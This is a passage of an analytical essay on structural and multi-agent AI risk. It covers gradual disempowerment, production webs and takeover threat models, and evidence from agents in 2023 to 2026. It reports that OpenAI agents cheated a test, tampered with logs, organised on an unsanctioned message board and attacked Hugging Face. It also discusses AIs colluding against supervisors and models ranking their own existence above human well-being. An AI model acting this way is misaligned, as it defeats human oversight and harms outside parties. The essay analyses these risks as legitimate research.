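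A catastrophe can involve many AIs without having a structural cause, and the reverse is also possible. If two superintelligent machines fight over the planet because each has the goal of controlling all of it, better goals would have prevented the war. But suppose two nuclear powers buy software that can track each other's hidden missiles. The software only sorts sensor data, and it works perfectly. Each government now fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike first.

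### Accidents, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI, called dangers like this one structural in a 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People had usually sorted AI's dangers into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Both categories focus on the last person who could have prevented the harm, such as a careless engineer or a criminal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look further back, at the pressures on that person and how technology changes them.

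One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It looks like an accident, because the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian but the designers had turned off the emergency brake. They reportedly did this because they feared that an overcautious car would look bad next to competitors' cars. Blaming the designers doesn't remove that pressure, and anyone who replaced them would face it too.

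Incentives play some part in almost every disaster, so the label "structural" is useful only if it fits some disasters better than others. One test is whether replacing the people involved would have changed the outcome. Climate change is clearly structural by this test, since replacing any one driver or oil company would have made little difference. The Uber case is less clear, because a more stubborn engineer might have kept the emergency brake enabled.

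### Getting what people measure

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI's researchers on reflective oracles, thought the stereotype of a sudden takeover by one malicious AI was probably not how failure would look. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slower failure that starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is visible, but badly for helping them decide whether they should.

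Crime figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 500. Preventing 200 burglaries would lower the recorded figure to 400, but making reporting so tedious that only 30 per cent of victims bother would lower it to 300 without preventing any. An AI that searches thousands of strategies for the lowest figure will find the one that discourages reporting.

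Christiano expected the same thing to happen in companies, legislatures and investment funds, with AI pursuing each target far more effectively than people do now. For a while people would notice the problem and choose better targets, as when a city surveys residents about burglaries they never reported. But as the economy became harder to understand, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and would have to train that AI on something measurable. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

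This account is credible because institutions already pursue bad targets. How far it holds depends on whether AI can also help people with questions whose answers are hard to measure. If AI advisers became as good at explaining what a policy does as at winning votes for it, the problem might shrink.

Christiano also described a sudden failure. Training tries out enormous numbers of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing its job is a good way to be given more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour might then select systems that are good at passing them. Many such systems could spread through companies, police forces and armies, behaving well as long as people could still recover from a mass failure. If a war or a large cyberattack made recovery impossible, they would all have a reason to stop cooperating at about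 the same time, even if they had never communicated.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. The scenario keeps the first claim of the single-agent picture, that the system is an agent, but drops the claim that only one system matters. The scenario depends on a fairly slow takeoff. Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, events would look more like the stereotype, and the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

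### The production web

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander had coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, turned a similar idea into a detailed story. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told it roughly as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that advises managers.
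2. The software turns out to be able to do most of the managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as mining, construction and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with one another. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside.
4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous pensions.
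5. Banks are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm.
6. People finally agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and everyone depends on them.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

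In Critch's second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow. Every version ends the same way, which Critch compared to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will probably get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

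If Critch is right, giving every AI a strong preference for human survival is only one possible remedy. Governments could also reduce the competition to tolerable levels. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and probably necessary.

The story is weaker as an argument that good goals are not enough, because the companies in it do not have good goals. Their software pursues whatever its early training rewarded, which is roughly production. A fully automated company that really served its shareholders would preserve the oxygen they need to live.

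But loyal companies could still do the damage if each mostly harmed other companies' shareholders. Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain $1 million from a process that does $5 million of damage, spread equally over the owners of all 1,000. Each company's own shareholders gain $1 million and lose only $5,000, so a loyal AI recommends the process. If every company follows that advice, the owners of each gain $1 million and lose $5 million. A $5 million tax on the process would stop it if governments could detect the process and companies could not move to a country without the tax. Critch's third version describes how those conditions might fail.

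### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this argument from companies to states and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, each institution loses a reason to look after human interests, even if no AI plans to take control.

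Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from people's work and $10 from automated companies. A general strike would cripple it. If the proportions are reversed, a strike costs it a tenth of its income, and it has much more reason to listen to the companies. Kulveit and colleagues stressed that such changes reinforce one another. For instance, automated companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-made media can make the resulting laws popular.

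Rich democracies spend heavily on children and pensioners, who have little economic power, but these groups have relatives who work, and most voters expect to be old one day. In a fully automated economy, everyone, including those relatives, would have little economic power. People could still vote, but a government with automated police and soldiers could ignore an election without needing human ones to obey.

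How dangerous this is depends partly on how fast it happens. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They urged institutional reform and called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

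If they are right, the second step of Critch's story could take decades, and voters and regulators would have time to respond. Critch would presumably answer that slow organisations lose to faster competitors. A new company that starts with AI managers does not have to persuade human ones to leave. This reply is stronger for software and finance, where newcomers can grow quickly, than for hospitals, courts and armies, where governments decide who may operate.

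### How several AIs can fail together

Research on groups of AIs starts from the interactions among the systems themselves. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures by whether the AIs share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** AIs with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, and both want to avoid a crash. One has learned to swerve left and the other to swerve right, which takes them to the same side of the road.
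- **Conflict:** AIs with different goals fail to cooperate. Two countries let AI control their border drones. Each system obeys its own government perfectly and answers every advance with a larger one, until there is a war that neither government wanted.
- **Collusion:** AIs cooperate when people want them to compete. Two shops let software set the price of an item that would sell for $7 under competition. Each program learns that the other matches any cut, so both keep the price at $10.

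The pricing example resembles an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market came to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they could not communicate.

All three failures can happen even when each AI does what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues conclude that work on single systems, which they consider far from finished, will not necessarily prevent these risks. They also warn that a group of harmless systems may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. The Australian government funded and published a report on the subject, *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

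Some of the remedies conflict. AIs that are better at making and keeping agreements are less likely to start a war, but they are also better at fixing prices or deceiving the people who supervise them.

### Why power might stay divided

These failures matter most if several AIs stay powerful for a long time. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave reasons to expect this in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026). Like Bostrom, Millidge compared the leader's head start with the speed of its self-improvement. Yudkowsky had once imagined rounds lasting seconds or hours, but in January 2026 training a new model commonly took three to six months. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead would be only one or two rounds ahead.

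Millidge also thought that AI research probably had diminishing returns, because steady gains had required rapidly growing investment, and that nobody could build chips and power stations in seconds. He considered all this weak evidence. An AI might learn new skills while running, as people do, or improve the ordinary software around its neural network without retraining it. Either could make the rounds much shorter.

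A lead is also useless unless the leader can stop its rivals in time. Millidge thought sabotaging their computers was the quickest method. A biological weapon might take weeks or months, and winning elections or buying up the market would probably take longer than the lead lasted.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this comparison into a simple model. One AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

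where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 60 days, the leader strikes 40 days before its rival is ready. If the lag is only 15 days, the rival is ready 5 days before the attack. The length of takeoff drops out of the model because both AIs take equally long. The model also assumes that the AIs cannot bargain and that a defence either works completely or does not exist, so it is better at showing what to measure than at giving a forecast.

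An AI that could not win at once might still win slowly, since a larger power has more resources to grow with. Human empires and companies eventually become hard to manage, but Millidge thought AIs might largely avoid that problem. He still expected several powers, reasoning from strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents ally against the leader. If one AI has 30 per cent of the world's power and five others have 14 per cent each, it can defeat any one of them, but three together outweigh it.

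An alliance against the leader has to form before the leader becomes too strong for it to stop. Millidge noted that players in a game can communicate instantly and mostly care only about winning, neither of which was true of historical empires. AIs might be more like the players than the empires. They might also agree to share the gains from peace, which players in a game cannot do. Such an agreement would keep power divided among the AIs but would not give people any of it.

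### Whether more AIs would protect people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values fit humanity's. People then have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if a single AI takes over, whereas if there are many AIs, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

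Whether that is an improvement depends on how many aligned AIs people need. The table gives the chance that people are safe under four assumptions. In the first three rows, each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'.

| Assumption | 1 AI | 3 AIs | 11 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI is enough to protect people | 10% | 27% | 69% |
| More than half must be aligned | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
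| Every AI must be aligned | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| All share the same training and the same flaws | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Whether a single AI is aligned may be a matter of luck, but luck hardly matters with a very large number of AIs. If each of 1,000 independent AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the number aligned will almost always be between 70 and 130. People are then almost certainly safe if they need 5 per cent of the AIs on their side, and almost certainly not safe if they need 20 per cent, so the outcome depends on what an aligned minority can achieve.

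The answer depends largely on whether attack is stronger than defence. If one hostile AI can release a disease that nobody can stop, every AI has to be aligned, and each additional one is another chance of disaster. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2001. If defence is at least as strong as attack, other AIs can contain a rogue one much as police contain criminals, but only if enough of them are willing. The friendly minority could also bargain on people's behalf as part of a larger coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

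Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. If the friendly tenth could always protect people in peacetime, many AIs would be better than one unless the chance of a ruinous war were above 90 per cent. If the friendly tenth succeeded only half the time, the threshold would be 80 per cent.

Defenders of the older arguments reply that the AIs would make peace with each other and exclude people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post, contrasts two views in this dispute. The Foresight Institute hopes that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, while Yudkowsky fears that equal AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. Such AIs might respect limits on how they treat each other and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

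Yudkowsky and Soares developed this reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a note on the website of their 2025 book. AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that they were honest, or jointly build a new AI to represent their combined interests. People could do neither, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trick. An AI that took people's property would not necessarily lose the trust of other AIs, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. They consider it "a hard call" whether a single AI would dominate, so their main argument does not depend on the lone winner in their story about Sable.

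Their reply is strong if none of the AIs cares about people, but weaker in the 10 per cent case, where some parties to the bargain would insist on including people and the others would have to give something up to overrule them. It also assumes that AIs can understand one another better than people can understand them. At first the opposite may be true, since a company can study its own AI closely and has good reason to hide the AI's workings from competitors' systems.

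People might try to use that period to make AIs supervise one another. In another note, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such AIs would probably collude once they were intelligent enough to matter. They would have the strongest reason to collude just as people were about to use their work to build an aligned superintelligence, which would end the AIs' chance of gaining power. This is a good reason not to rely on supervision when building an aligned superintelligence, but it applies less to using AIs to catch ordinary faults in weaker systems.

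The 10 per cent could also change. Millidge argued that in a world of many AIs, developers can learn from the failures of early ones, whereas with a single dominant AI they get one attempt. He doubted that researchers in 2015 could have made GPT-4 behave well without having seen a language model, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. Competition might lower the figure by favouring AIs that devote no resources to people. If 5 per cent of the aligned AIs lost out to competitors or changed their values each year and were not replaced, only about 36 per cent would remain after twenty years.

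Allowing one AI to become dominant is risky, but preventing it also has drawbacks. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that if one project seemed about to take over the world, nuclear-armed rivals might attack first. Millidge noted that better computer security and defences against biological weapons would make it harder for a hostile AI to seize control, but would also stop a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones.

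## What language model agents show, 2023 to 2026

Most of the arguments so far were about machines that nobody had built. Since 2023, developers have turned language models into agents, so researchers can now check parts of the single-agent picture against working systems.

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task and writes its next action, such as a command or a web search. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the task is finished. A company can run the same trained model in thousands of these loops at once, each with its own task and text.

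### Agents that finish long tasks

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months. If the best model can manage one-hour tasks today, in a year the best model would manage tasks of 3.3 hours at the slower rate and nearly 11 hours at the faster rate.

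To test whether progress had sped up, the research group Epoch AI fitted different curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures, including the time horizon, showed acceleration. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

By late 2026, agents were completing very large jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention agents translating Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

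A long time horizon shows that a model can finish long tasks, but not how it behaves when it meets an obstacle. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides better evidence of that behavior. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the incident, reports that within four hours agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

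This behaviour fits the first claim of the single-agent picture, because the models worked towards an outcome and looked for new steps when something blocked them. But the outcome was success on a test that OpenAI had set, so the cheating does not show that the models had goals that would outlast the test. Drexler had argued that a system with a limited task has little reason to cause trouble beyond it. The incident shows a weakness in relying on this argument, because the easiest way to complete a limited task may lie outside the limits people had in mind.

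### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

The evidence on whether language models have coherent goals is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function fits the preferences that models express. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, so that each pair produced a probability instead of a single answer.

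They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that a model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. When one set of numbers predicts a model's choices across hundreds of events, its preferences are coherent in the sense that decision theorists use.

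Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles in the models' preferences, which no utility function can fit. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Some of the rankings were disturbing, with models placing their own existence above human well-being.

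However, a model gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences. It may rank events consistently because it has learned how people rank them, without wanting any of them to happen. The single-agent picture requires goals that guide what a machine does, and a consistent ranking is only part of that.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. They divided a model's error into two parts:

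Error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. If a model answers the same question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered among the options, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be low for a machine that steadily pursued the wrong goal and high for one that made random mistakes.

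The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about its own disconnection.

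Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

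That conclusion depends on error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This ratio can rise whether the model is becoming safer or more dangerous. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 40 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error-incoherence of 75 per cent, even though both components of its error are smaller.

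Averaging several answers also makes a model more coherent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group and bias stayed the same. In the example, averaging six answers would cut the larger model's variance from 3 to 0.5, and its error-incoherence from 75 to 33 per cent. An agent usually cannot average its actions, because it cannot undo them, but many copies could vote on a plan before one acts, and the group could then behave more like a coherent agent than any single copy does.

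The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that training had rewarded the right thing. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing, which is the case most central to the single-agent picture.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task. Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models complete much longer tasks, so their mistakes probably accumulate more slowly. Neither study shows that a model has a lasting goal for the world as a whole.

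### Self-improvement through a laboratory

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's 11-week study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined results from released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

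The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions.

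Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. To reach four without faster growth in computing, methods must contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
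2. Finding better methods takes computing for experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers now need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI multiplied productivity by about twelve. A July calculation in METR's (2026) note on coding gives a much lower figure. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time writing code and that AI multiplied their code output by eight. In a simple economic model, this makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the result is between 2.3 and 2.7. These estimates assume that AI helps only with coding, so they would be too low if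 it also helps with other work. They may be too high if the new code is merely longer.

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

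The speed-up may not extend to every part of research. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Genewein and colleagues also expect limits. Even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips indefinitely.

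AI can speed up research without running it. The process at a laboratory looks roughly like this:

1. Staff use many copies of the current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results.
2. Staff choose which ideas to pursue, and the company pays for the chips to test them.
3. The laboratory trains and tests a new model.
4. Copies of the new model join the work on the next one.

The process is closer to Good's chain of machines that design their successors than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, because no copy rewrites itself. It differs from both because people make many of the decisions. Genewein and colleagues add that improvement can come from proofs, tools and worked solutions that a model produces and later models learn from or consult, as well as from better code or designs. Groups of AIs might also improve by specialising and using the resources they save to grow. All these processes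 could stall if nobody can judge the results quickly and well enough.

The loop therefore supports the claim that gains in ability help produce further gains, but it gives much less support to the idea that one system's goals survive the process. A new model's goals depend heavily on how the laboratory trains it. Training on an older model's output might pass on some of that model's habits, and the older model would have more influence if it also chose the training methods. The laboratory will look more like the self-improving machine in the picture as staff hand over more decisions to models.

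### One agent or thousands of copies

The number of copies may soon become enormous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down). If this continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, and for every copy developers can run today, they could in principle run more copies than there are people.

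Whether these copies are one agent or many depends on more than whether they use the same trained network. Three tests are useful:

- **Shared goals:** do the copies give up their separate tasks for a common one?
- **Shared memory:** does what one copy learns reach the others?
- **Correlated errors:** do they make the same mistakes at the same time?

Statisticians have a formula for the last test. If the errors of *N* copies have an average correlation of ρ, the copies are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent judges. A thousand copies are equivalent to only about 3.3 judges when the correlation is 0.3, compared with a thousand when it is zero.

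The incident at OpenAI shows how the tests can apply. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

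The agents on the board came to share goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, they set aside their separate tasks and often helped others with no benefit to themselves. Mowshowitz compares them to agents that use their own choice to predict what similar agents will choose, as in the game between two identical programs that MIRI's researchers studied. But some agents also recruited or pressured others, which a single agent would not need to do to itself.

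They also had a shared memory of more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor when its computing budget was running out, and the successor then assigned jobs to the rest. Most of OpenAI's agents never found the board and took no part. Communication was therefore a large part of what turned separate agents into something like an organisation.

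Mowshowitz reports that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Contact may explain only part of this, because unwilling agents may have stopped using the board.

The agents on the board differed from the rest, which is still a reason not to treat everything OpenAI was running as one agent. It is also a reason for caution about using many agents as independent checks on one another, because agents that can communicate may start to fail together.

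Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Hägele and colleagues cite studies that found that the errors of more capable models become highly similar. Their distinction between bias and variance helps explain how copies of one model behave. The copies have the same bias, so they tend to share the model's systematic faults, but variance can still lead them to different answers on a long and difficult task.

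One running model can also look like a group. Evans and colleagues call the internal debate in reasoning models a "society of thought". This kind of debate increased when developers rewarded a model only for accurate answers, presumably because it helps with reasoning. But the perspectives all appear in the same text and lead to one answer, so by the tests of shared goals and memory they form a single agent.

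| Case | Shared goals | Shared memory | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that work for separate customers | No | No | Likely |
| OpenAI's agents on the message board | Partly, after they met | Yes, through messages and files | Likely |
| Copies that one agent creates for parts of a task | Usually | Whatever they pass to one another | Likely |
| A debate inside one model's reasoning | Yes | Yes | Very likely |

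The number of agents therefore depends on how a company deploys a model. It could run a million copies as separate services and later connect them to a common memory and goal. That could make it true that only one system matters, even if no one had built a larger machine.

### What close rivals show

By December 2026, no AI had taken control of the world, and no laboratory was far ahead of all its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models close to the best available. This closeness is evidence that methods have spread, as Hanson predicted, and that several companies can afford the necessary hardware. It also counts against any forecast that the first broadly capable agents would let one project overtake everyone within days.

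The evidence from current agents is a weaker guide to what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky expected the sudden gains to come after that point, and people still make many of the important decisions at the laboratories. As Ord pointed out, faster research also makes a lead of a few months worth more, so rivals can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

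Released models may also misrepresent the gap, because laboratories keep stronger models for themselves. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies evidently believe that secrecy can protect a lead. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, but the range of estimates is too wide to be sure.

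People could lose control even in a close race. OpenAI's agents reached the files they were seeking at Hugging Face without help from a dominant AI. They were far from holding power over anyone, though, and had mostly stopped by the time they lost access.

### Four readings of the evidence

Evans and colleagues conclude that the next intelligence explosion will come from societies of people and AIs. To keep such societies safe, they propose institutions with fixed roles and rules, like a court, which can function no matter who the judge is. For example, government AIs would audit the AIs that companies use to hire people.

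The message board supports Evans and colleagues' expectation that agents will organise themselves, but the agents did so in a way that worked against the people running the test. Evans and colleagues could answer that this is why people need to design the institutions. A harder problem is keeping an auditor independent of the AI it audits. If both come from the same model, or from models with similar faults, the auditor may miss the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

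In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, then combines their work. None of the four could have written the report alone. People would still use cheaper specialist agents because using the most powerful model for every small job would cost too much.

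There might be no clear moment when a patchwork of agents became generally intelligent, and tests of individual agents could miss it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring for tasks that groups can do but their members cannot do alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also want agents to trade with one another in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and real financial systems.

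Part of Tomašev and colleagues' argument is already out of date. They wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, which left many gaps for other agents to fill. Fewer gaps remain as single models become more capable, which also weakened Drexler's case for specialised services. The argument from cost is stronger, because a cheap model can still be good enough for most jobs. But Tomašev and colleagues also expect some groups of agents to develop goals that differ from their members' own, and a patchwork of that kind could itself become the single agent that people feared.

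Genewein and colleagues, who treat collectives as one of four paths to superintelligence, observe that today's groups of AIs often gain efficiency more from many copies working at the same time than from specialisation. This weakens the comparison with human societies, which owe much of their success to the division of labour. They also expect AI groups to need fewer layers of management, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. A large collective might then be much more centralised than a human company and harder to distinguish from a single agent.

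Yudkowsky and Soares hold that today's systems do not settle what a superintelligence would be like. On this view, the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured and the laboratories' reliance on human staff are features of immature technology, and training for longer tasks may remove both. This is reasonable, especially since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But it also limits the evidence on their own side, because cheating by agents in 2026 is then equally weak evidence about a superintelligence. Stronger evidence for their side would come from models whose errors became more consistent as their tasks grew longer, that kept the same goals from one generation to the next, or whose copies worked towards a common end without first having to find one another.

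## Did the picture steer research?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a message board and caused a kind of trouble that few safety researchers had studied. Critics had pointed out this gap for years, and some blamed the single-agent picture. Drexler wrote in 2023 that people had given too much weight to the idea of superintelligence as an agent, and that this had "skewed the balance of alignment research". Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety researchers had mostly studied individual systems, assuming that general AI would arrive as a single system.

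Hammond and colleagues agree that researchers have neglected the risks from groups of AIs, but they do not attribute this to the picture. They point out that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and that even a single agent presented many unsolved problems.

The critics' complaint combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. Researchers put too much effort into agent foundations, the mathematics of ideal agents.
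2. They put too much into superintelligent agents in general, including experiments on whether today's models deceive people.
3. They put too much into single systems, including ordinary chatbots, and too little into how AI systems affect one another.

Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is work on a single system, but it need not involve ideal agents or superintelligence. For each claim, a critic has to show that the effort was large, that the picture caused it, and that other work would have been worth more.

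### The ideological version

Gebru and Torres make a broader charge in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics, and that the discriminatory attitudes of that movement survive among people who build AGI. As a result, they write, AI systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

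On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. That question concerns what companies build, whereas Drexler and Tomašev were writing about what safety researchers study. Gebru and Torres also draw attention to people whom AI already harms, and they suggest a motive for companies, which may benefit if regulators worry about a future machine instead of present products. Counting papers cannot test whether companies have that motive. Testing it would take evidence about how they lobby and how regulators respond.

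The history of eugenics also does not explain why some people pictured AGI as a single agent, though the ideology may help to explain why people wanted AGI. Moravec and Kurzweil both hoped that people would leave their biological limits behind, yet both expected a great many artificial minds.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Drexler reached a similar position in his model of AI services without any argument about eugenics, so readers can accept Gebru and Torres's recommendation even if they reject the historical account behind it.

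### What people have counted

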